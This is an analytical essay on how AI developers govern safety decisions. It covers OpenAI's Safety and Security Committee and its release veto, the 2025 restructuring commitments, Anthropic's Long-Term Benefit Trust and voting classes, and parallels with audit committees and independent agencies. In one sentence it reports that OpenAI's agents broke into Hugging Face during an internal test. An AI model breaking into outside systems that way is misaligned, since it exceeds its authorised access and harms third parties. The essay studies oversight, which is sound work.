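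A developer could also disclose weaknesses before anyone agrees on a standard. Section 404 requires a company to report weak controls but not to fix them, and lenders and investors then charge the company more for their money. Auditors found inadequate controls at 16.9% of the companies they checked in 2005 and at 2.4% in 2010, according to Coates and Srinivasan. However, investors punish bad financial controls because bad accounts cost them money. They have less reason to punish a weak safeguard when its failure would mostly hurt other people, so disclosure alone would do less for AI safety.

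Accountants also need a licence, and those who audit listed companies answer to the PCAOB. AI evaluation has nothing as developed, though the law could supply both licensing and inspection. Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is a harder problem. A large accounting firm has many clients and can survive the loss of one, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an evaluator that offends two of them may have lost much of its market. Funding evaluations through a compulsory fee on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would reduce this dependence more than a rule that lets a board committee choose the evaluator.

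Legal liability carries over to AI safety only in part. Sarbanes-Oxley penalizes false statements about a company's accounts, and a law could likewise require a chief executive to certify that the company has reported all its safety tests. Liability for the harm itself is a weaker deterrent, because an accident can cost far more than the company is worth. The analogy therefore fails for the worst accidents, so somebody must have the power to block a release.

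### Errors that nobody discovers

False accounts tend to be discovered eventually, because the reported cash doesn't exist or the customer never paid. The company then has to publish a correction. Regulators can trace the error to the people who approved it, and researchers can count the corrections and examine which committees allowed the errors.

A bad safety decision may leave no such trace. Suppose a careful committee approves twenty models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while a careless committee approves twenty with a 3% chance each. The careful committee has an 82% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careless one has a 54% chance, so the careless one will probably look just as good. When a committee holds a model back, nobody learns what the release would have done, and rivals can describe the delay as a waste of money.

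Because of this difference, overseers cannot judge safety committees mainly by whether disasters happen. They would need more frequent evidence, such as records of near misses and repeated tests after release. A developer could also make narrow predictions, for example that outside testers will not break a particular safeguard within 200 hours of work. Those predictions would fail often enough to show whose judgment is poor. Overseers would still learn little from them about rare catastrophes, because a team can be right about one safeguard and wrong about whether the safeguards as a whole are adequate.

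### Past accounts and future harm

An audit mostly concerns past events, while a safety decision depends on what a model might do once millions of people can use it. But accounts also contain forecasts. An auditor has to consider whether a company is likely to stay in business, and a bank must estimate how many of its current loans will go bad.

Altamuro and Beatty (2010), another study in the review by Coates and Srinivasan, looked at banks after new rules in 1992 made them report on their internal controls. The banks' estimates of loan losses became more accurate. Outside scrutiny can accompany better forecasts as well as more honest records. But a bank has thousands of old loans to learn from and finds out within a few years whether its estimates were right. A developer with an unfamiliar model has no such history, and better reporting can't supply it.

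This limits what an examiner can honestly certify. She can report that the developer ran the agreed tests, that the results are complete, and whether they fall above or below the threshold in the developer's policy. She can't certify that the model is safe the way an auditor can certify that accounts fairly present last year's finances. A public seal of approval could do harm if customers and politicians read it as a promise about the future.

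Critics can make a serious case against relying on independent committees for AI safety. Accounting was a more favourable setting because it had accepted standards, trained examiners and errors that eventually surface, yet even there researchers could not find a clear gain from making every committee member independent. AI developers might also move the manipulation elsewhere, as finance chiefs did, for instance by leaving out tests that a model would fail. Enron's directors had respectable credentials and a clean opinion from a famous auditor, which probably reassured investors for longer than was justified.

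The critics' case is convincing against a committee that only receives reports. It is weaker against inspectors who can run their own tests, since the evidence from accounting is most encouraging where somebody outside management examined the work. But even with good inspection, a safety committee would differ from an audit committee. The shareholders who elect an audit committee's members generally want accurate accounts. A safety committee would sometimes have to cost those shareholders money to protect people who have no vote, and it would need the power, which audit committees lack, to stop the company from selling a product.

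## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has authority from the company's board to delay a release. The board set up the committee in May 2024, soon after the two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the first members, so the person most responsible for OpenAI's commercial success also helped to oversee its safety. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and served with three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

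The committee belonged to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would keep only the powers of a minority shareholder.

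The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which her office took to mean "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. After both attorneys general pressed the company, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26% stake in the business and the sole power to appoint the business's directors.

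### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for about twenty commitments. The commitments to California are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. Those to Delaware are very similar, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

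On safety and security matters, the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the document that sets a company's basic rules. It goes well beyond ordinary PBC status, under which the board decides how to weigh the different interests (Claims Journal, 2026).

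OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the OpenAI foundation, whose directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, not to investors. OpenAI's public benefit corporation must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

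This last power matters because management writes the thresholds. Suppose OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking exercises, and a new model completes 45%. Management can release it without breaking the policy. The SSC can still stop the release, perhaps because the previous model completed only 10%, or because the exercises were too hard to show what the model can do in practice.

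The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but cannot sit on the PBC's. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and receives all the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. As chair, Kolter can therefore hear the company's revenue plans without voting on them or having a duty to investors.

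California's memorandum requires the PBC to fill its audit, pay and nominating committees entirely with independent directors, but it sets no such rule for the SSC. Only the SSC's chair has to stay off the PBC's board. All three directors who served with Kolter in 2024 also sit on that board, so a majority of the committee could be people who help run the business.

OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The notice gives the attorney general time to object to the change but no power to block it.

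### A model's path to the committee

In September 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model the top cybersecurity risk rating in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, such a model goes from the employees who test it to an internal advisory group, then to the company's leaders and finally to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

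The employees who test the model choose the tests and decide how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability. If they stop after two days on a problem that the model would have solved in four, the score will understate the model's ability, and nobody who sees only the score can tell. The SSC depends on management for the basic facts and, unless it has testers of its own that OpenAI has not disclosed, for the people who could check them.

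The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, then judges whether the results cross a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. At this stage, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depends on management for a fair summary. If two members of the advisory group thought the safeguards were too weak and the rest disagreed, the SSC might learn only that the group was satisfied.

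Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the recommendation. Management also largely controls the schedule. If the committee gets the evidence three days before the planned launch, it can still refuse, but it will have little time to investigate and will know that each extra day costs the company money.

The SSC can then accept management's decision, ask for more evidence, require more safeguards or stop the release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the same campaign's review of how far OpenAI has kept its commitments. If the committee requires a new safeguard, PBC engineers build it and PBC employees usually report whether it works, so the committee depends on management again.

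The chair is entitled to the information that the PBC's directors receive, so if management doesn't tell them about a worrying test, this right doesn't give him the result either. He would have to rely on the foundation's broader right to free access to the PBC employees, research and models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the foundation and the PBC disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides.

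This broader right could be very useful because it lets the SSC ask for a team of PBC researchers to repeat a test, or for direct access to a model before launch. But the committee would first have to suspect that something is missing, and the researchers would still have managers and careers at the PBC. For the SSC to win a dispute, the foundation's board would have to rule against a company that nearly all of the board's members help direct.

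An outside auditor, paid advisers and an anonymous complaints channel make an audit committee's job easier. California's memorandum gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee none of these, although the committee's unpublished documents might.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four organisations that will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they will have access to some of the same material as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This could give the SSC evidence that management did not produce, if the assessors can report bad news directly to the committee.

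### How commercial arguments can return

In the earlier example, the company rejected the $400 million delay because it counted only its own share of the harm. OpenAI's mission-only rule would change that result. Its directors must count the whole $1 billion reduction in expected harm and ignore the $400 million, so they would delay if nothing else mattered.

But people also lose something when they have to wait for a useful model. The mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, and Delaware's attorney general describes it as including both the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. Directors can therefore argue that a delay harms the mission. They should delay only if

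(reduction in probability) × (harm to everyone) > benefits that people lose by waiting.

Management might estimate that three more weeks without the model would deprive users of $1.2 billion in benefits, for instance through slower medical research and weaker defences against hackers. The directors would then have to approve the release, even if nobody mentioned profit.

Revenue can even serve as evidence in such an argument. Customers pay for a model because they expect to gain at least as much as they spend, so $400 million in lost sales suggests at least $400 million in lost benefits to customers. Counting those benefits puts the revenue that the rule excluded back on the same side of the calculation.

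A good reply to this argument is that most customers won't go without AI for three weeks. They'll use an older model or a competitor's, so they lose only the difference in value between that model and the new one. If the difference is a tenth of the new model's value to them, a delay that costs OpenAI $400 million in sales might cost customers about $40 million. Directors who follow the mission-only rule carefully should therefore estimate a much lower cost for short delays than the finance department does. But someone on the committee has to make this point and needs the figures to support it.

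Other commercial arguments are harder to answer. Management can say that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The OpenAI Charter, whose principles the PBC must use in carrying out the mission, partly limits the argument about rivals by committing OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI can deny that a particular rival meets this description. Also, as Not For Private Gain noted, the commitment isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

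Directors are not allowed to consider the foundation's financial interest as a stockholder, but they could also argue against stopping a release because a poorer foundation would fund less medical research and so do less for humanity. The foundation's stake in the PBC was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost it about $2 billion. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The foundation will also receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and the campaigners warned that this could make the SSC favour speed.

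OpenAI often describes its commercial success and its mission as complementary. In *Our structure*, it says its structure is meant to make sure that they "advance together." In a November 2026 essay, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI because of the gains in science, medicine, business and cyber defence. It also supported limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Someone who sincerely holds all these views could cite the mission to support either most releases or a long pause.

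The rule still does some good. Directors can't openly justify a release by saying the company would otherwise miss its sales target. A shareholder who sued over a costly delay would be suing directors for following the company's own certificate of incorporation. An argument about benefits to the public is also easier to test than one about the share price, because an outsider can ask which people would benefit, by how much, and whether they could wait three weeks.

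The rule also applies only to directors. Engineers, product managers and executives who aren't on the board make most of the decisions that determine how safe a model is, and the attorneys general did not require them to ignore profit. The board can tell them to ignore profit, but it never sees most of their decisions.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Both the mission-only rule and the SSC's approval right apply to "safety and security." Neither attorney general published a definition of that term, but California's memorandum gives some guidance. The SSC oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment," and its members must decide every question it takes up on the mission alone.

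This doesn't settle which questions the committee can take up. Delaying a model because it might help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety decision. Other decisions could be either safety decisions or ordinary product decisions, such as letting an existing model read and answer a user's email, doubling the number of tasks an AI agent may carry out without human approval, or moving computing power from safety research to a new product. The campaigners regretted that the mission-only rule doesn't clearly cover lobbying, even though a company might oppose a safety law to protect its profits.

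Management probably makes the first decision about most of these cases because it sees them first. If it treats the email feature as a product update, the SSC may not hear about it until after the launch. The committee could demand to review such updates, and the contract behind its approval right may specify what happens if management refuses. California's attorney general was due to receive a copy of that contract, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

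It's also unclear how much power the committee has before a release. A model can do harm while only employees are using it, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. The memorandum's reference to "model development" suggests that the SSC oversees training and internal tests, but the memorandum's only example of a stop order is one that halts a release. The SSC would have a good argument that its general power to require safeguards includes ordering a pause in training, but an unfriendly management could dispute it.

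If the foundation and the PBC disagreed about these terms, the foundation would have to enforce its contract against a company with almost the same directors. California's attorney general could also take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco. A judge would then have to define "safety and security," perhaps while OpenAI was waiting to launch the disputed model.

### The campaigners' review

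Not For Private Gain published its compliance review in September 2026. Its five authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode, two organisations that campaign for stricter control of AI. They called the restructuring a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral. They also had no access to OpenAI's records, so they relied on public information. But they checked each commitment separately and gave OpenAI credit where they thought it was due.

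They checked twenty commitments and rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumed compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the foundation's resources and the independence of the PBC's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. They did not claim to have proved an outright breach of any commitment.

Their main complaint was that the two boards were nearly identical. At the time, nine of the foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The foundation is supposed to supervise the PBC, so if the PBC's board makes a mistake, the same nine people, acting as foundation directors, have to recognise it.

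Directors who sit on both boards must consider only the mission when making safety decisions for either one, which reduces their conflict of interest. On other decisions, the PBC's directors also consider investors' interests. A director who has approved an ambitious sales plan may find it hard to disregard that plan when a safety delay would ruin it. OpenAI must give directors who sit on both boards annual training on their different duties, provided by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

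The reviewers also found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the heads of two more OpenAI customers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, would join both boards.

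These ties vary in importance. BNY can buy AI from several developers, and its chief executive has little reason to endanger the public for an early release. D'Angelo's case is more troubling, because Quora sells access to AI models and he was on the SSC in 2024. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another assessment by critics, D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also personally owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

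The ban on fees for audit committee members wouldn't cover most of the customer ties, because customers pay OpenAI rather than being paid by it. The PBC's board also decides which of its own members are independent, and Altman is the only member who works for the company. The PBC would therefore have the independent majority it has promised if the board treats only employment as disqualifying, but might not if it also counts other ties, such as those to customers.

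The reviewers found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help it oversee the PBC. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in May that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." That is hard to reconcile with an arrangement in which a committee of the foundation is supposed to check the PBC's work. Part-time directors can't follow a company with thousands of employees by themselves. The SSC may have helpers that OpenAI hasn't announced, and it can borrow PBC employees, but those employees would depend on the company they were checking.

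The rating for the mission-only rule has the weakest support. The reviewers pointed to the Hugging Face incident and other failures as signs that the PBC may not be putting safety first. But a serious accident can also result from carelessness or bad luck, even if nobody was thinking about shareholders. Showing that the directors broke the rule would require records of what they considered. In 2025 the campaigners had asked the attorneys general to make the SSC write down its reasons for important decisions, which would provide such evidence.

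### OpenAI's case for shared directors

OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards, saying it wants the mission and commercial success to advance together and wants to avoid "fragmented governance." It also claims its structure has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and points out that the foundation can replace the PBC's directors at any time.

The argument about fragmentation has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards know what the business is doing and can change its plans long before a finished model reaches the SSC. A completely separate foundation board might learn about problems late and fight with the PBC over documents. It would also have to choose other people to run the PBC, who might care less about the mission.

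However, Kolter's position suggests that a director can be well informed without a vote on the PBC's board. If observer status gives him the information he needs, it could do the same for other SSC members. OpenAI could then keep several shared directors for coordination and still fill the SSC with people who have no duty to investors.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI took a step in this direction on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the SSC. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on tests of advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations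 in his government role.

Christiano is unusually critical of OpenAI for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also stressed that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

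His estimates show how much the outcome of the mission-only rule depends on who applies it. Suppose that a loss of control would kill half of the world's eight billion people, and that a three-week delay would lower the chance of it by 0.01 percentage points. The delay would then save 400,000 lives on average, which would outweigh the benefits of almost any early release, so a director who accepted these figures would vote to delay. A director who thought the delay would have no effect on this risk would count only the lost benefits, and would be following the same rule by voting to release.

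The committee depends on management for facts, and Christiano's expertise should help with that. He knows how employees test models and can ask why they left out a particular test or stopped early. But Enron's audit committee failed even with an expert as its chair, and Christiano can't run the tests himself and has only one vote on the committee.

### The two deadlines of October 2026

Within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI had to have a second foundation director, besides the chair of the SSC, who was not on the PBC's board. The compliance review criticised the company for not yet naming one, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement but calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

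Delaware required at least two directors who serve only on the foundation's board, and Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy that. It is slightly unclear whether they satisfy California's memorandum, which refers to at least one "current" foundation director besides the chair. If this means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the PBC's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the foundation's board alone. Because Christiano was a new member, the number of directors on both boards stayed at nine. Moving one of them would have left eight, which would hardly have made the board more independent, and Christiano probably adds more to the SSC than most of them would have.

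OpenAI seems to have missed the other deadline. The PBC promised to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which would make the first one due by about 28 October 2026. It does not appear to have published one by the end of November, the month California sued the company over its safety practices. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late.

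The campaigners wanted this report to cover how OpenAI defines "safety and security," when the SSC has required safeguards or delays, how management informs the committee about incidents, and how much money and staff the committee has. The memorandum requires only a public account of progress toward the mission, and it lets the PBC, the company the SSC is supposed to check, write that account.

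## Who appoints and removes the overseers

A veto over releases gives an overseer little power if the chief executive can replace that overseer. Suppose a safety committee of three votes two to one for the $400 million delay in the earlier example. A chief executive who picks the members can replace one of the two with someone more likely to oppose the delay, then hold the vote again. This may never be necessary, because members who want to keep their seats will consider the risk of removal before they vote.

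OpenAI gave its safety committee a strong veto, but the committee belongs to a foundation, and nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can't stop a release, but its trustees, who own no part of the company, choose most of the company's directors.

### The trustees and the directors they elect

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that public benefit corporation status was too weak by itself, because it doesn't make directors answer to the public or give them any incentive to protect it. Anthropic therefore created a body of five trustees. They hold a single special share, Class T, that lets them elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

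Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Newer trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This is stricter than the rule for audit committees, whose members may own stock in the company they oversee.

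But the directors whom the trustees elect can own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, owns 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that a charitable fund he established was interested in buying up to $300 million of stock, and listed a proposed $3 million purchase connected with another director, Christopher Liddell. Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, make up the board's safety and risk committee. These sums are small compared with the founders' holdings of roughly $20 billion each, but Anthropic has clearly limited its trustees' financial interest in the company more than its directors'.

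The trust has also lost some of its knowledge of AI. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reported that two of the original trustees left early. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Bernanke and Cuéllar have useful experience running or serving on institutions that must resist political pressure, but it won't help them much to judge whether Anthropic tested a model properly.

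### Counting the votes

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and some of them carry votes without any claim on the company's value.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
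| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | A short list of matters | No |

General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. Four of the seven founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote and win against everybody else, including the other three founders. The founders' own Class A shares give each of them about another 1.6%. If all seven agree, they have

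50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

and all other shareholders together have 38.7%. Selling more Class A stock would leave the 50.1% intact.

Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust's majority and the founders' majority apply to different votes. The trust alone elects four of the seven directors. It has no vote on the other three, whom the founders choose with their 50.1% majority.

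Public investors could decide a general vote if the founders were divided. When no majority of the remaining founders agrees, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split evenly over a proposal, it would pass with 60% of the total if 60% of Class A votes favoured it.

### Who can overrule the trust

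The trust's protection depends on how hard the trust is to change. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to change it before Anthropic listed its shares. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the terms without the trustees' consent.

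The last route was a failsafe meant to protect investors from trustees who misused their power, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because without those details outsiders couldn't know whether two large investors could abolish the trust or whether almost every shareholder would have to agree.

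The title of Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, suggests that in June 2026 the worry was still about investors. Under the share structure Anthropic revealed in October, outside shareholders have at most 38.7% of general votes, so they couldn't reach a supermajority of those votes without the founders. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees would probably give their consent through their Class E shares, which exist for a few specified matters.

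Requiring employees' consent has some value because many of Anthropic's staff joined out of worry about AI and could refuse to help the founders remove inconvenient trustees. They would also know more about the dispute than public investors. But most of them own Anthropic stock, as do the founders, so both groups would lose money if the trustees threatened a long and expensive pause. OpenAI's staff, many with valuable equity, helped reverse its board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Anthropic's employees wouldn't need to threaten to resign if they could vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

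### As the founders leave

As founders leave, fewer of them are needed to direct the Class F share. It takes four while seven remain, three when five remain, and only two when three remain. Those two would still control 50.1% of general votes.

The arrangement ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic then cancels both the Class F and the Class E shares without paying for them. The process takes about a year and a half from the day the fifth founder leaves.

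The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. This slows hostile investors, who could no longer replace the whole board at one meeting. Delaware law also normally lets shareholders remove a director from such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

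Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. It would still choose most directors, and the founders would no longer have a majority of the other votes. But the employees' special shares would also be gone. If stockholders could still overrule the trust, ordinary investors would decide whether to do so, and they have the least reason to accept a costly delay. The trust could therefore have more power over the board than it has now, but less protection from investors.

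Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who doesn't share the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but those provisions are a poor substitute for having the right people choose the directors.

### Electing directors is not the same as stopping a release

Anthropic calls the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but the check is indirect. The prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or setting strategy, and they can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. They can only give advice and change the directors who supervise him.

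Suppose management plans to release a model in ten days that the trustees would consider too dangerous. The trustees first have to learn about the problem. They can then advise management to wait, but management can decline. Next they can turn to the four directors they elected. If the other three directors side with management, all four have to vote for the delay, because a single defector gives management a majority. The trustees can replace the defector, but they have to find someone who is willing to serve and understands the evidence well enough to overrule the company's own researchers. All of this would be hard to do in ten days.

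A vacant seat, like a defector, can leave the trust's appointees without a majority. The trust elects four of the seven authorised directors, so if one of its seats is empty, the board can split three to three. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in May 2026, after the director Jay Kreps left.

Even a director the trustees chose carefully may vote for the release. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must weigh stockholders' interests even in decisions about safety. The trustees can pick directors who care about catastrophic risk, but they can't order them to disregard the cost of preventing it.

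The company's managers also have some influence over the choice of directors. Because the trust controls the board majority, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Carcello and colleagues' work on audit committees suggests that directors may be only formally independent if the chief executive helped to choose them. Anthropic's trustees have the final say on four seats, but their choice is limited if most of the candidates come from a committee that includes the president.

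The trust is better suited to slow disputes. If Anthropic weakened its safety framework over two years, or repeatedly cut the budget for testing, the trustees would have time to notice, warn the directors and replace those who did nothing. Directors who expect this may act earlier. The trustees have not yet had a public confrontation with management, so outsiders cannot tell whether they influence it privately or simply go along with it.

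Anthropic has had commercial reasons to make sudden intervention difficult. TIME reported that during OpenAI's crisis in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. His answer was meant to reassure people who feared that a board might dismiss a successful chief executive overnight, but it should be less reassuring to anyone who wants the overseers to have that power in an emergency. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised the same difficulty when Anthropic went public, arguing that the company's structure leaves it unclear who can say no when money and caution conflict.

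### Borrowing from independent agencies

American government has long protected some officials from the people who appoint them. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, five members with staggered seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. Its statute lets the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," which excludes disagreements over policy.

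A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, would bring these agencies' protection from removal and different incentives into AI companies. A company could, for instance, appoint a chief safety officer for a single six-year term, pay her a fixed salary and give her no shares. In the earlier example, the $400 million delay would cost her nothing. She also couldn't be reappointed, so approving the release wouldn't help her keep the job for another term.

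A safety officer needs both job security and no stock in the company. If she can't be fired but owns $20 million of stock, she still has a reason to approve a profitable launch. The risk of losing her job would also give her a reason to approve it, even if she owned no shares. And if she hopes to join another developer when her term ends, she may not want a reputation for blocking models.

Central banks offer the most encouraging evidence for independent overseers. Politicians are often tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later, much as a company might release a model now and leave others to bear the harm. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no apparent loss of growth. Independence may not fully explain the lower inflation, since countries with strong opposition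 to inflation are also more likely to create an independent bank. Inflation figures are also published monthly, so the public can judge a central bank far more easily than it could judge an overseer who claims to have prevented a disaster.

A legal limit on removal does little for an official who must stay out of office while she challenges her dismissal. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming that they had neglected their duties. The Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office during her lawsuit, although in 1935 it had upheld the legal limit on removing FTC members. A safety officer in her position might win her case a year after the company released the model.

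Companies would find such protection even easier to evade. A president can't abolish the FTC, because Congress created it by statute. A board that creates a protected post can usually abolish it, move its staff elsewhere or stop sending it important decisions. If the protection is only a term in an employment contract, the company can break the contract and pay damages, which would be trivial beside a $400 million launch. The protection would have to be in the company's charter or in law, and changing it would have to require the agreement of someone other than management. It would also need to keep the officer in her post until a judge had ruled on her removal.

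### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took a different approach. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians who review its decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Users can appeal to the board when Meta deletes their posts. The board selects a small number of cases and publishes its reasons. Meta must obey the ruling on the post unless that would break the law.

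Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, and announced another $150 million in 2022. It can't take this money back if it dislikes a decision. Members may serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees may remove members for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. Meta appointed the trustees and chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other members. Still, it has much less control over the board's members than an ordinary company has over its internal reviewers.

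The board used this freedom in May 2021. It upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but criticised the company for making the suspension indefinite, a penalty its rules didn't contain. Facebook had asked the board to settle a politically dangerous question, and the board told the company to decide itself within six months and give a proper justification. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

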